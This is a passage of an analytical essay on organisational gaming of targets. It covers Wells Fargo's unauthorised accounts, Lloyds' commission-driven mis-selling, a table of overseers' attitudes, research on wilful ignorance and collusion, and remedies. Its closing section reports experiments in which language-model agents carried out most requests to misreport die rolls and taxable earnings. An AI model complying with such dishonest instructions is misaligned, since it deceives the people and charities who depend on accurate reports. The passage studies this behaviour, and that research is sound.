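Staff could see their results every day, and managers ranked branches and districts against each other. The bonuses were modest. In early 2012 a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn $250 a quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800. Staff caught cheating rarely mentioned this money but often mentioned pressure from their managers. They had an interest in blaming pressure, but the dismissals suggest that they had reason to fear for their jobs. The OCC counted about 8,520 employees whom the bank dismissed for poor sales performance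 between 2011 and autumn 2016, more than the 5,300 it dismissed for breaking the sales rules in nearly the same period.

### From unwanted accounts to unauthorised ones

In the mildest gaming, which involved no false records, bankers persuaded customers who already had a checking account to open a second one, or signed up their own relatives. One branch manager had a teenage daughter with 24 accounts and a husband with 21. Bankers also delayed opening accounts from December until January, when the "Jump into January" campaign set higher daily targets.

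Other practices deceived the customer. Some bankers told customers that a product came only as part of a package when it was available separately. Others opened accounts or ordered cards without asking, which was possible because the bank's computers did not require evidence of consent. Opening products without the customer's consent accounted for 39 per cent of the allegations of sales misconduct between 2008 and early 2016.

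The bank also measured the quality of sales, and staff gamed those measures too. One was the share of new checking and savings accounts in which customers had deposited more than a trivial sum. That share fell from about 90 per cent in 2005 to below 80 per cent in 2012. At one stage bankers got credit for a new account only after $100 had been deposited in it, so some moved money from a customer's existing account into the new one, a trick known as simulated funding. The bank also telephoned customers to ask about the service, and some staff replaced customers' phone numbers so that the bank could not reach them.

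Consultants later identified 1,534,280 accounts opened between May 2011 and July 2015 that staff might have funded in this way. Some were probably genuine, since customers also move money between their own accounts. In 2017 the bank extended the search back to 2009 and raised its estimate of potentially unauthorised accounts of all kinds to about 3.5 million.

### Branches, regions and the head of retail banking

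Wells Fargo officially opposed the gaming. Its written rules banned sales manipulation, and from 2002 it trained staff to recognise it. Lawyers working for the directors read 1,341 files on employees who had left over sales misconduct. Most of these employees had admitted it. Junior staff often said that their branch manager had told them to do it, but only nine files included an accusation that a district manager, one level higher, had given explicit instructions. The lawyers deliberately chose files that involved managers, so these figures don't represent all the cases, but they suggest that managers above the branch rarely needed to order misconduct because pressure was enough.

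Regional leaders disagreed about the goals. Pam Conboy took Arizona from last place to first in the bank's sales rankings within two years. She told a district manager to stay above the 87.5 per cent minimum for funded accounts, but warned of the "opportunity costs" of aiming for 100. Tolstedt presented her as a model and had other regional leaders study her methods. Lisa Stevens, who ran the west coast, argued for lower goals and described the problem to the bank's chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin. Tolstedt told her to stop talking to Loughlin.

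Tolstedt had understood the danger for years. In 2004 she wrote to John Stumpf, the future chief executive, that banks which rewarded staff for daily sales alone were "asking for trouble". That August an internal investigator reported that cases of gaming had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004, and that staff felt they could not meet their goals honestly. The investigator recommended that the bank consider reducing or abolishing the goals. Wells Fargo's directors found no evidence that Tolstedt received this report, but she did receive similar warnings. In 2010 an employee wrote to her that the goals were now forcing staff to cheat. In 2012 an internal team advised her deputies to stop raising the goals. The bank cut them slightly for 2013, but they were still unattainable.

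Her division openly tolerated unneeded accounts and called them "slippage". Witnesses said Raphaelson thought it acceptable to sell ten poor accounts to get one good one. In August 2012 a member of his team warned that strict enforcement could make bankers attempt fewer sales. In the simple model of gaming described earlier, audits leave real effort unchanged, but these managers feared that checks would also reduce honest selling. That gave them a reason to be lenient about gaming even if they disliked it.

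Unauthorised accounts are harder to explain in this way, because no one could defend them as an honest attempt at a sale. The best evidence of the division's attitude is how it set its own checks. Around 2012 it began to search account records for suspicious patterns. By the OCC's account, about 30,000 employees a month showed signs of simulated funding, but from July 2014 the division referred only the most extreme 0.01 per cent for investigation:

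30,000 × 0.0001 = 3 employees a month

A suspicious transfer does not prove misconduct, and nobody could have investigated 30,000 people every month. But the bank could have examined a small random sample of them to estimate how many had cheated.

The division had also suspended this monitoring for several months after October 2013, when the *Los Angeles Times* reported that the bank had dismissed staff for cheating. The directors say the aim was to look for the root cause of the problem, while the OCC says it was to limit dismissals. A November 2013 email from Patricia Callahan, the bank's chief administrative officer, supports the OCC's account. She wrote that she and her colleagues were trying to limit the damage from further dismissals, "hoping the LA Times story doesn't become national". Both motives may have been real, since Callahan went on to say that a wider review of sales practices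 was needed.

After the scandal, Wells Fargo began to email customers automatically when someone opened an account in their name. The same check would have been inexpensive ten years earlier. It would not have caught everyone, because some bankers were already entering their own email addresses in place of the customer's, but it would have made opening an unauthorised account much riskier.

Tolstedt wanted the unneeded accounts, since she knew about them and preferred them to lower sales. Her division dismissed people for unauthorised accounts, so she did not simply approve of those. But she defended the sales goals that led to them, and her division set its checks to find very few. She therefore counts as wanting them in the weaker sense that she avoided learning how many there were. The directors take the milder view that she and her risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, probably withheld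 information to deal with the problem in their own way rather than to encourage misconduct.

### What the chief executive and the board knew

By late 2013 Stumpf knew that the bank was dismissing about 1,000 of its retail employees a year, or roughly 1 per cent, for breaking the sales rules. He took this as good news because he thought it meant that the other 99 per cent were behaving properly. In May 2015 he wrote to a colleague, "This is not systemic." But the 1 per cent included only the employees the bank had caught, and the bank was dismissing that share every year.

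Stumpf was slow to investigate, partly because he admired Tolstedt and believed in cross-selling. He later agreed in sworn testimony that the problem had been systemic since the early 2000s. His optimism about the 1 per cent suggests that he at first misread the evidence rather than ignored it, and so missed the scale of the gaming. He had much less excuse after the newspaper reports and a lawsuit by the Los Angeles city attorney in May 2015. That summer he challenged Tolstedt to try managing without sales goals, but he let them continue for another year.

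The bank's control departments did little better. Internal auditors rated the system for detecting sales misconduct "effective" in December 2013, because it found offenders and the bank dismissed them. They did not ask bankers why so many were cheating. Loughlin asked the right question in October 2012, when he wondered in an email to Raphaelson whether individual sales goals led to low-quality sales. He had no authority to change the goals, and in early 2015 he accepted that the retail division was making progress.

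The board's risk committee discussed the lawsuit on 19 May 2015. It had asked how many people the retail division had dismissed for sales misconduct. The presentation mentioned 230 dismissals, all from one investigation. The full totals were 1,229 in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014, together about eleven times as many. A draft had included the share of branch employees dismissed, about 1 per cent, but someone deleted this figure during a conference call. Nobody the lawyers interviewed could remember why. Emails suggest that Russ Anderson, with Tolstedt's support, argued that the figure was unreliable, although the head of internal investigations had defended it. Several directors later said that the presentation had misled them.

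Tolstedt refused to be interviewed for the directors' investigation, on her lawyers' advice. When the report came out, her lawyers said they strongly disagreed with its attempt to blame her and that a full examination of the facts would lead to a different conclusion. There were some grounds for suspicion, because the directors were judging events they had taken part in. Enrique Hernandez, one of the four directors who led the investigation, had chaired the risk committee throughout, and he appears in the report as Tolstedt's sharpest critic. Another of the four, Stephen Sanger, had been the board's lead independent director.

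The directors did criticise the board for being too slow to centralise risk control, accepting vague assurances from managers and not pressing harder for Tolstedt's removal. But they could have been harder on themselves about the missing total. The committee had asked for it, did not get it and waited another year. The audit committee received accurate yearly figures in May 2016.

A criminal case later supported the claim that Tolstedt hid the numbers. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination and admitted her part in a 2015 memorandum for the OCC that left out how many employees had lost their jobs over sales misconduct. The board probably missed the scale of the gaming because managers concealed it, though it would have found out sooner if it had asked firmer questions.

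Concealment began separately at two levels of the bank. Bankers changed customers' phone numbers so that the bank's surveys could not reach them, while Tolstedt's team hid from the board and the regulator how many employees had been dismissed. Managers between those levels talked quite freely about junk accounts.

### The regulator's cases and the limit on the bank's size

The directors say executives failed to appreciate a problem. The OCC made the more serious allegation that executives "turned a blind eye" because the sales model was profitable, and that they designed controls that would miss most of the misconduct. It also accused the bank's top lawyer and two auditors of failing in their duties. The OCC had supervised the bank throughout those years, so it had its own reputation to protect.

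Eight former executives settled for a total of $43.175 million (OCC, 2025). Stumpf paid $17.5 million and Tolstedt $17 million, and both accepted bans from the banking industry. Raphaelson also accepted a ban and paid $925,000 (OCC, 2020).

The other three fought the charges at a 38-day hearing before an administrative law judge. The judge concluded that sales misconduct had threatened the bank's safety, soundness and reputation, according to the *Executive Summary* (2022) from OFIA, the office that employs such judges. In January 2025 the acting head of the OCC imposed penalties far higher than the agency had first sought. OCC (2025) explained that Russ Anderson had failed to challenge the bank's incentive pay between 2013 and 2016.

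All three appealed. A lawyer for Paul McLinko, one of the auditors, told Banking Dive that the case would finally go before judges who did not work for the OCC, but the agency settled before that happened. OCC (2025) announced the auditors' settlements in April, and American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* reported Russ Anderson's later that year. The table compares these outcomes with the penalties OCC (2020) originally sought.

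| Former executive | Sought in 2020 | Imposed in January 2025 | Settled later in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claudia Russ Anderson, retail risk officer | $5 million | $10 million | $0 |
| David Julian, chief auditor | $2 million | $7 million | $100,000 |
| Paul McLinko, executive audit director | $500,000 | $1.5 million | $50,000 |

The final sums are weak evidence of what these three people knew. Russ Anderson's settlement required no payment, which does not clear her, but no independent court ever upheld the findings against her. The OCC's strongest evidence is therefore the emails and testimony it collected, not its rulings.

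Wells Fargo suffered a heavier penalty than any of its executives. In 2018 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, barred it from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. The Federal Reserve lifted the limit on 3 June 2025, after the bank had improved its governance and risk management (Federal Reserve, 2025). Meanwhile, other large US banks had increased their assets by 18.5 to 141.8 per cent, according to *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead* (2025). The Federal Reserve ended its last public order against the bank on 5 March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026).

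### Who gained from accounts that earned nothing

Wells Fargo earned nothing from most of the accounts that customers never funded. FTI Consulting, which worked for the directors' lawyers, found that only 1.7 per cent of those it examined had incurred charges that the bank did not reverse. The bank usually closed such accounts automatically within 60 to 90 days. Opening and closing them cost money, so the accounts by themselves probably lost the bank money. Some customers also lost money, and by November 2019 the bank had refunded at least $42.9 million in connection with its sales practices.

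FTI's figures suggest that unauthorised products had only a tiny effect on the cross-sell ratio, although the OCC alleged that they had raised the ratio and, with it, the share price. Removing all the unfunded accounts lowered the ratio by at most 0.02 in any quarter, for example from 6.16 to 6.14. Also removing the suspected cases of simulated funding and unauthorised credit cards lowered it by at most 0.04 in total. The effect was probably small because the bank closed empty accounts quickly. In the last quarter of 2012, though, the correction turned a small rise in the ratio into no change, which investors might have noticed.

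FTI did not remove products that customers had agreed to but did not need, so the ratio may still have been a misleading measure of customers' loyalty. In February 2020 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $3 billion to settle federal investigations, including $500 million to settle charges that it had misled investors about its cross-selling.

Individuals gained more clearly. Bankers kept their jobs and managers rose in the rankings. Tolstedt received millions of dollars a year in incentive pay, and the bank explicitly considered record cross-selling when deciding her awards. But the larger gain came from the legitimate sales that the same pressure produced. The OCC accepted that unreasonable goals had increased these sales, and the retail division earned more than half of the company's profits. Tolstedt had a strong reason to protect the goals even though they also led to fake accounts, which she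 had little reason to want for themselves.

### Lloyds and the profitable bad sale

At Lloyds, a bad sale could earn the group money directly. In December 2013 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat customers, fined two of the group's banks £28,038,800. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2013) covers January 2010 to March 2012, when about 1,900 advisers sold investments and "protection", mainly life and illness insurance, in the branches of Lloyds TSB, Halifax and Bank of Scotland. The banks earned an average commission of £600 on each protection policy, compared with £60 on a regular investment plan. The group wanted more protection sales, partly for the higher commission and partly because it believed many customers lacked cover.

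The bonus rules had a sharp threshold, much like those of Soviet factories. A typical mid-level adviser at Lloyds TSB earned £2,808 a month before bonuses.

| Share of sales target reached | Individual monthly bonus |
|---|---|
| 99% | £0 |
| 100% | £420 |
| 102% | £477 |
| 138% | £1,488 |

The sale that took an adviser over the target could earn them £980 if they also received the bonus for selling the right mix of products. From January 2011, an adviser who stayed below 90 per cent of the target for nine months could lose almost a quarter of their basic salary.

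The main safeguard was a scoring system called the "risk gateway", which advisers had to pass to receive a bonus. Reviewers checked a selection of each adviser's sales. Until July 2011, however, Lloyds TSB assumed that every sale it had not checked was suitable:

pass rate = 1 − (failed sales / all sales)

If an adviser made 100 sales and reviewers checked two and failed both as potentially unsuitable, the adviser's pass rate was still 98 per cent, because unchecked sales counted as passes. Sales volume also counted towards the overall score, so an adviser in danger of failing could raise that score by selling more.

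During this period 229 Lloyds TSB advisers received a bonus when all of their checked sales had failed. For many of them, only one sale may have been checked, and a sale that failed the check was not always unsuitable. When the group later reviewed 420 of its highest-risk advisers, 54 per cent of the first files were potentially unsuitable, but it expected to find only 14 per cent unsuitable after contacting the customers.

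### How profit changes the reason to check

Take a bank that sells 100 policies at £600 commission each, of which 14 are unsuitable. Suppose that it can find all 14 by spending £20 on checking each policy. Suppose also that each bad sale will cost £3,000 in compensation and fines if a regulator exposes it. (The commission and the 14 per cent come from Lloyds; the other figures are invented.) The checks pay for themselves only if

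chance of exposure × 14 × £3,000 > cost of checks + lost commission

| | Bad sales earn £600 each | Bad sales earn nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checks | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Lost commission | £8,400 | £0 |
| Chance of exposure needed | about 25% | about 5% |

In the earlier model, commission raises a bank's gain from each unit of gaming, so the expected penalty from exposure must be about five times as large before checking is worthwhile. A regulator can offset this by raising penalties or making exposure more likely. Lloyds' two banks earned about £212 million in commission on all these products during the period. Even if 14 per cent of that came from unsuitable sales, which is probably too high because the reviewed advisers were the riskiest, it would amount to about £30 million. The fine alone was nearly that much, before any compensation. But the FCA said the case arose from a wider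 review of sales incentives, which its predecessor published in September 2012. Without that review, the sales might have remained profitable for longer.

This reasoning shows that Lloyds had a motive for weak checks, but not that its senior managers acted on it. The FCA blamed their "collective failure" to recognise advisers' pay as a serious risk. The committee that approved the bonus schemes monitored how many advisers failed the risk gateway, but did not understand how lenient it was. The FCA did not find that senior managers knew unsuitable sales were widespread and preferred to keep the commission. Lloyds settled early for a 20 per cent discount on its fine, so no hearing tested what individual managers knew.

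They had good reason to be suspicious. A regulator had fined Lloyds TSB £1.9 million in 2003 for selling unsuitable bonds, and found that pressure to meet sales targets had contributed. In 2004 Lloyds TSB abolished an earlier system of automatic demotion after reviewing whether it treated customers fairly. It brought back a milder version in 2011 without considering why it had dropped the first one. By autumn 2013 the group had also set aside £6.325 billion to compensate customers for mis-sold payment protection insurance, a separate and much larger scandal.

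A targeted check would have been easy. After the regulator's visit in 2011, Halifax looked at 31 advisers who had been close to demotion in May but had improved their sales in June. It had concerns about four of them. One owed the bank nearly £5,000 in bonuses paid in advance. In the last week of the quarter, he had sold himself and his wife insurance that they apparently could not afford.

Lloyds began to change its bonus schemes and controls in October 2011, two months after the regulator gave its feedback, and had ended automatic demotion by February 2012. It told Employee Benefits that it accepted the findings. Lloyds made these changes well before it was fined, as we would expect if its senior managers had missed the gaming. They most likely did miss it, though through carelessness after several warnings.

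Local sales managers at Lloyds had less excuse, because reviewers told them when an adviser's file failed. Their own bonuses also depended on what their advisers sold. Some probably wanted the gaming, at least in the sense of letting it continue, but the FCA published no evidence about individuals. Wells Fargo's executives earned far less from each bad sale than Lloyds did, yet the evidence that they avoided looking is much stronger. The profit on a bad sale is a reason to ask what managers knew, but answering that question takes evidence such as emails and testimony.

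## How the cases divide, and how far the sorting can be trusted

The table lists the verdicts on the main cases. It divides "wanted" into overseers who knew of the gaming and those who avoided finding out, because the evidence for avoidance is usually weaker.

| Case | Overseer | Verdict | Test that decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet output units | Top leadership | Missed | Aftermath: it changed the unit |
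| Soviet false reports | Local party leaders | Wanted: knew | Concealment: only from higher levels |
| Soviet false reports | Top leadership | Opposed in campaigns, otherwise wanted: tolerated | Aftermath: mostly mild penalties |
| Riazan meat | Regional leaders | Wanted: knew | Warnings: they silenced complainants |
| Riazan meat | Khrushchev | Wanted: avoided knowing | Warnings: he ordered no investigation |
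| English waiting lists, false records | Ministers and health department | Opposed | Warnings: they ordered spot checks |
| English ambulance times | Health department | Wanted: avoided knowing | Cheap check: not repeated |
| Stafford Hospital, neglect | Hospital board | Wanted: avoided knowing | Warnings: it left them unresolved |
| Stafford Hospital, neglect | Health department | Missed | Knowledge: too remote |
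| English waiting-list removals, 2025–26 | Ministers | Undecided | Cheap check: results not published |
| US veterans' waits | Phoenix hospital leaders | Wanted: knew | Knowledge: staff had told them |
| US veterans' waits | Headquarters | Opposed, then wanted: avoided knowing | Cheap check: dropped |
| Chicago tests | City school officials | Missed | Knowledge: totals looked sound |
| Score inflation in other states | State education departments | Wanted: avoided knowing | Cheap check: national test ignored |
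| Atlanta tests | Superintendent's administration | Wanted: avoided knowing | Warnings: it withheld an expert's report |
| Atlanta tests | State of Georgia | Missed, then opposed | Warnings: it investigated |
| Wells Fargo, unneeded accounts | Head of retail banking | Wanted: knew | Knowledge: she defended the goals |
| Wells Fargo, unauthorised accounts | Head of retail banking | Wanted: avoided knowing | Cheap check: set to find very few |
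| Wells Fargo, unauthorised accounts | Board | Missed | Concealment: managers withheld totals |
| Lloyds, unsuitable sales | Senior managers | Missed | Aftermath: they changed the bonuses |

In 12 of the 20 rows, the overseer wanted the gaming at least some of the time, and in seven of those 12 it avoided knowing about it. No case with good evidence about several levels fits a single category. Chicago looks purely "missed", but the evidence covers only the city's officials.

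In the Soviet factories, Riazan, the veterans' hospitals, Atlanta and Wells Fargo, people in the middle of the hierarchy wanted gaming that the top had forbidden. None of the five top levels opposed it from start to finish. Three tolerated it or avoided finding out about it for a time, while the state of Georgia and the Wells Fargo board missed it for years. So in few cases in this set did people simply defy an overseer who was watching for gaming.

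In at least five cases, a workable check already existed and somebody chose to stop it, weaken it or leave it unused: the veterans' hospitals, the ambulance services, Wells Fargo, the state school tests and Riazan. Lloyds also had an easy check available, but there is no sign that anyone proposed it before the regulator's visit.

### Which cases become known

We know about all these cases because somebody exposed them. Gaming that suits everyone involved produces few complaints, so it probably stays hidden more often than gaming that an overseer is trying to stop. Harrison's inference about undetected Soviet fraud is based on a similar idea.

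Suppose 300 organisations have a gaming problem, and the overseer opposed the gaming in 100 of them, missed it in 100 and wanted it in 100. If outsiders learn of 40 of the opposed cases, 20 of the missed and 10 of the wanted, then wanted cases make up 10 of the 70 known, or 14 per cent, although their true share is a third. Someone who knew how likely each kind of case was to be exposed could correct for the difference, but nobody knows those chances.

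Relying on well-known cases may bias the sorting in the other direction. Journalists and inquiries are drawn to ignored warnings, so an overseer who discovers gaming and quietly fixes the measure may never become a well-known case, and a ban that works leaves no case to find. Even the finding that levels of a hierarchy usually disagree could partly reflect selection, since gaming is more likely to come out when somebody in the hierarchy objects.

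A case that researchers found without a scandal is therefore useful. *Middle Managers and Corruptive Routine Translation* draws on a 15-month study of a telephone sales unit in a large telecommunications firm, where middle managers were forcing staff to deceive upper management about the unit's results. According to the University of Kansas School of Business's *Study sheds light on how, why middle managers can coerce employees* (2017), the unit did field salespeople's paperwork in return for claiming some of their sales. Managers hand-picked the employees who met senior executives, and urged staff to act drunk and wander off at a company function. In Insurance Journal's *How Middle Managers Coerce Employees into Deceiving Upper Management* (2017), the professor who led the study blames upper management for concentrating on the numbers and not checking. This is only one firm, but as at Wells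 Fargo, the middle level wanted the gaming and the top level missed it.

### Who ran the inquiry

Overseers often investigate themselves or choose the investigators. Investigators then have a reason to find that subordinates defied the rules or hid the facts, because either finding protects whoever commissioned the inquiry. The conclusion that Wells Fargo's board missed the gaming depends heavily on a report by its own directors, although Tolstedt's guilty plea supports part of that conclusion. Georgia's governor appointed the Atlanta investigators to examine the city's schools, not the state's failure to look sooner.

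A claim of ignorance is especially hard to assess, because an overseer who truthfully says "I did not know" may have arranged not to know. McGoey (2012), in *The logic of strategic ignorance*, studied the American licensing of Ketek, an antibiotic linked to liver failure. She found that doctors, regulators and manufacturers often competed to claim the least knowledge of a drug's safety and effectiveness, because ignorance helped them deny liability afterwards. Van Portfliet and Fanchini (2023), in *How to study strategic ignorance in organizations*, quote her definition of strategic ignorance, which includes "deliberate insulation from unsettling information".

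Evidence that damages the party who produced it deserves more weight. The verdict on the veterans' headquarters is among the firmest because it rests largely on the department's own memo and an official's account of why the department dropped the certificates. Outside regulators have interests too, as the OCC did in the Wells Fargo case.

### Warnings in hindsight

All seven verdicts of "avoided knowing" depend on ignored warnings or unused checks, and both look clearer once the outcome is known. In an experiment by Brownback and Kuhn (*Understanding Outcome Bias*, 2019), people judged how hard others had worked. The judges could see the effort exactly, but luck in the results still influenced them. Independent judges did not correct the bias. Judging effort differs from judging a response to a warning, but an inquiry that begins after patients have died could easily make a similar mistake.

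One safeguard is to ask how convincing the warnings were when they arrived. Suppose that one unit is gaming for every 50 that are honest, and that a gaming unit is ten times as likely as an honest one to prompt a complaint. Each independent complaint multiplies the odds by ten:

odds after n complaints = (1/50) × 10ⁿ

| Independent complaints | Odds of gaming | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 50 | 2% |
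| 1 | 1 to 5 | 17% |
| 2 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 95% |

These figures are invented, but they show why a busy overseer might reasonably set aside one anonymous letter and not three independent warnings. Three letters repeating the same rumour count as little more than one. By this standard, the anonymous letter about an Atlanta principal proves little, while ignoring twenty inspectors' reports on veterans' waits is much harder to excuse.

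People in charge can also miss gaming for a long time for innocent reasons. Marinovic and Szydlowski model a monitor who is unsure whether they can detect manipulation. The monitor becomes discouraged after repeatedly searching and finding nothing, and the agent can then manipulate the figures at little risk.

### Experiments on choosing not to know

The best-known experiment on avoiding knowledge is in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007). In it, one person chose between two options that affected both their own payment and another person's.

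| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| The person choosing gets | $6 | $5 |
| The other person gets, if interests conflict | $1 | $5 |
| The other person gets, if interests agree | $5 | $1 |

When people knew that interests conflicted, 74 per cent chose B, giving up a dollar to help the other person. A second group did not know whether interests conflicted, and both possibilities were equally likely. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44 per cent did not. Among those in the second group whose interests did conflict, only 37 per cent chose B.

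The click itself might have put people off, because it took some effort and delayed their payment. Larson and Capra (2009) therefore replaced the button with two folders, one that revealed the other person's payment and one that did not, so that both choices took the same effort. They also kept the choices secret from the experimenters. Even so, 53 per cent chose not to know, and generous choices fell from 78 to 22 per cent. Only half of their 54 students made these decisions, so the percentages are imprecise.

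Later studies have mostly confirmed the result. *Willful ignorance in social decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) compared 14 of them, in which between 16 and 73 per cent of participants stayed ignorant, or 45 per cent overall (1,492 of 3,332). *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis, covered 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. According to Neuroscience News, it found that 40 per cent avoided learning the consequences, and that people were 15.6 percentage points more likely to be generous when told the consequences than when they could stay ignorant.

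The results vary widely, and that range matters as much as the average. Grossman and Hua report that far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to actively choose to, and fewer still when they were shown the information unless they declined it. Some studies found no effect, and inattention may explain a sizeable share of the ignorance.

These results show a weakness in the categories. An overseer who missed gaming would have objected had they known, but so might one who avoided knowing, since many people in the experiments behaved well once they had the facts. Asking overseers whether they would have stopped it can't separate the two, so we have to ask why they didn't look. Grossman and Hua report that people readily seek information when ignorance no longer excuses selfishness. So an overseer who investigates disappointing figures but never suspiciously good ones is probably avoiding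 knowledge, whereas an inattentive one would neglect both.

The experiments mostly involved small sums and people with no professional duty to find out. They show that avoidance is common enough to consider seriously, but not how likely it was in any one of the cases.

### Ignorance inside organisations

Overseers in real organisations usually rely on other people for information. *Shooting the Messenger?* (Shalvi, Soraperra and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 322 participants in Lyon. Decision-makers chose between €9 and €15, knowing that one of the options would cancel a donation to charity. Advisers usually knew which option it was, and could either tell them or send a picture of a cute animal.

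When decision-makers could choose their adviser, a quarter of the advisers suppressed the information most of the time, and about a quarter of the decision-makers avoided advisers who kept informing them. Advisers also withheld information when the computer assigned them at random and they had no need to please anybody. They mostly followed their own preferences about the donation. An overseer can therefore remain ignorant without asking to, so the lack of an order to keep quiet proves little. How the overseer chose its advisers and what happened to those who brought bad news are better evidence.

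*Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations* (Alvesson, Einola and Schaefer, 2022) treats wilful ignorance as a matter of degree and separates how strongly someone prefers not to know from how hard the facts are to discover. In one example, a head teacher may have had doubts about some teachers but did not visit their classrooms, although this would have been easy. A successor did visit them. The first head's reluctance was probably mild, and the same seems true of Lloyds' managers, since they acted soon after the regulator's visit. Wells Fargo's retail division resisted for years. Sorting cases only into "missed" and "wanted" groups the mildly reluctant head teacher either with people who were deceived or with people who fought to stay ignorant.

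Overseers can also have good reasons for leaving a free check unused. Cowen and Glazer (1996) show that agents sometimes shirk more when the overseer is better informed. For example, if a prize depends on passing a threshold, an agent who is measured exactly can stop once the threshold is safe, while one who is measured less exactly may do extra to be sure. *Monitored by your friends, not your foes* describes an experiment on another reason, that close monitoring by a manager may discourage a worker from gathering useful information.

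These reasons could excuse an overseer who never introduced a check, but they are less convincing when an overseer stops an existing check because the results are embarrassing, as the veterans' headquarters did.

### When the supervisor sides with the agent

The economist Jean Tirole published a model of collusion in hierarchies in 1986. An earlier version, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), describes a hierarchy with a principal at the top, then a supervisor, then an agent. In its example, a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, and the principal sees only how many arrive. An engineer inspects a sample and reports the number of faults, but can understate it.

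If the principal can see every payment between the engineer and the worker, the solution is easy. The principal pays the engineer a fixed wage, so the engineer has no reason to lie, and bases the worker's pay on the engineer's report.

Hidden payments undo this arrangement. Suppose the worker loses £100 for each reported fault and the engineer finds four. An honest report costs the worker £400. If the worker secretly gives the engineer £200 to report none, each is £200 better off. The principal could pay the engineer £100 for every fault reported, so that lying gained the pair nothing. But if they shared their income, the engineer's payments would cancel the worker's losses, and the worker would have no reason to be careful. In this extreme case, Tirole finds that the supervisor (here, the engineer) is useless to the principal at any price.

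The principal can do better by tying the engineer's pay to something else related to quality, such as customers' returns. Tirole expects most hidden payments to take forms other than money. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in a French tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers.

*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) also considers a deal made before any inspection, in which the agent pays the supervisor not to monitor. The supervisor then has no false report to hide, because there was no inspection. To the supervisor's superiors, this could look like an honest failure to detect anything.

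In Tirole's model, the top level may have missed the gaming because supervisors it hired in good faith gave it false reports. That defence is weaker if the top level knew that its supervisors gained from the same figures as the agents. At Wells Fargo, the retail risk officer reported to the executive who set the sales goals, and the board could have questioned that arrangement without knowing about any fake accounts.

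### Matching the remedy to the attitude

The sorting is least secure where it separates overseers who missed the gaming from those who avoided knowing about it. The 12 rows under "wanted" include seven overseers who avoided knowing. If all seven had in fact missed the gaming, "wanted" would fall to five rows and "missed" would rise from six to 13. That would matter because each attitude calls for a different remedy.

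| Attitude | Remedy that fits | Likely result of a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted | Change what the overseer gains from the figure | If it had only missed the gaming, the faulty measure remains |
| Missed | Improve the measure or the checks | If it wanted the gaming, it leaves the new checks unused |
| Opposed | Enforce the rule more firmly | If it wanted the gaming, junior staff take the blame while the pressure continues |

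Two of the cases show the waste. The veterans' department had good instructions for detecting false dates, which would have helped an overseer who wanted to find them. Wells Fargo dismissed thousands of employees for breaking its sales rules but kept the goals that led them to do so.

When the diagnosis is uncertain, a weaker remedy that doesn't depend on the overseer's goodwill may be the better choice. In the earlier model, with pay of 1 per unit, gaming is 0.5 without audits and falls to 0.1 with good ones. Suppose that *q* is the chance that the overseer would leave its own audits unused. Expected gaming is then

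0.5q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.4q

An outside auditor who knows the organisation less well might impose only half the expected penalty. Gaming would then be 0.3 whatever the overseer wanted, so the auditor does better whenever *q* is above one half.

The outsider also has to stay independent. Tirole argues that long relationships make collusion easier to sustain, and suggests that this is why organisations hire consultants and governments move officials between posts. The contrast between Riazan's long-serving allies and Kirov's frequent dismissals fits his argument, though Kirov's methods would be a harsh way to keep auditors independent.

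## AI agents given targets: experiments on who is responsible for the gaming

In the human cases, investigators had to work out from memos and testimony what the people in charge had wanted. Experiments with AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, avoid much of this difficulty because researchers either write the overseer's instructions themselves or record what each participant asks for. They then check separately whether the agent cheated, and they can repeat a task with only the instruction changed. However, most of these tasks are short and artificial, and some of the models are now old.

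### People who let a machine cheat for them

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) first examined human behaviour in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants in the United States watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported the results, earning one cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so honest reports earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60.

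Some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had a simple program do it. They instructed the program by writing a rule for each number, choosing a set of example reports for it to learn from, or turning a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By giving exact rules | about 75% |
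| By choosing examples | about 50% |
| By setting a goal | about 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, those assigned to one of the three kinds of instruction could choose to report the rolls themselves instead of using the program. About half used it, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

Here the participant is the overseer and the program is the agent, so the dishonest participants wanted the gaming. Those who chose examples for the program to learn from probably knew how it would behave, because a separate group mostly predicted its behaviour correctly for each set. Köbis and colleagues suggest that a vague instruction spares people the discomfort of spelling out a lie. Similarly, in the experiments on choosing not to know, people behaved more selfishly when they could avoid learning the consequences.

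The 15 per cent figure needs some caution because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. People who set it at random would have been honest about 14 per cent of the time. Carelessness is less likely to explain dishonest rules, and honesty was still 20 percentage points lower when people used rules than when they reported for themselves.

The researchers then replaced the simple program with language models and compared them with human agents. They asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language, and about a quarter of the instructions requested some cheating. People requested it equally often from humans and machines. In another version, participants had to declare earnings that carried a 35 per cent tax for the Red Cross, and they requested slightly more cheating from machines than from humans.

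The agents' compliance differed much more than the requests did. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for full cheating, although they earned more by obeying. The language models carried out about 60 per cent in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die-roll task. When people delegate to other people, many dishonest orders fail because the subordinate refuses, as Helene Donnelly did at Stafford Hospital, and delegating to these models removed much of that protection.

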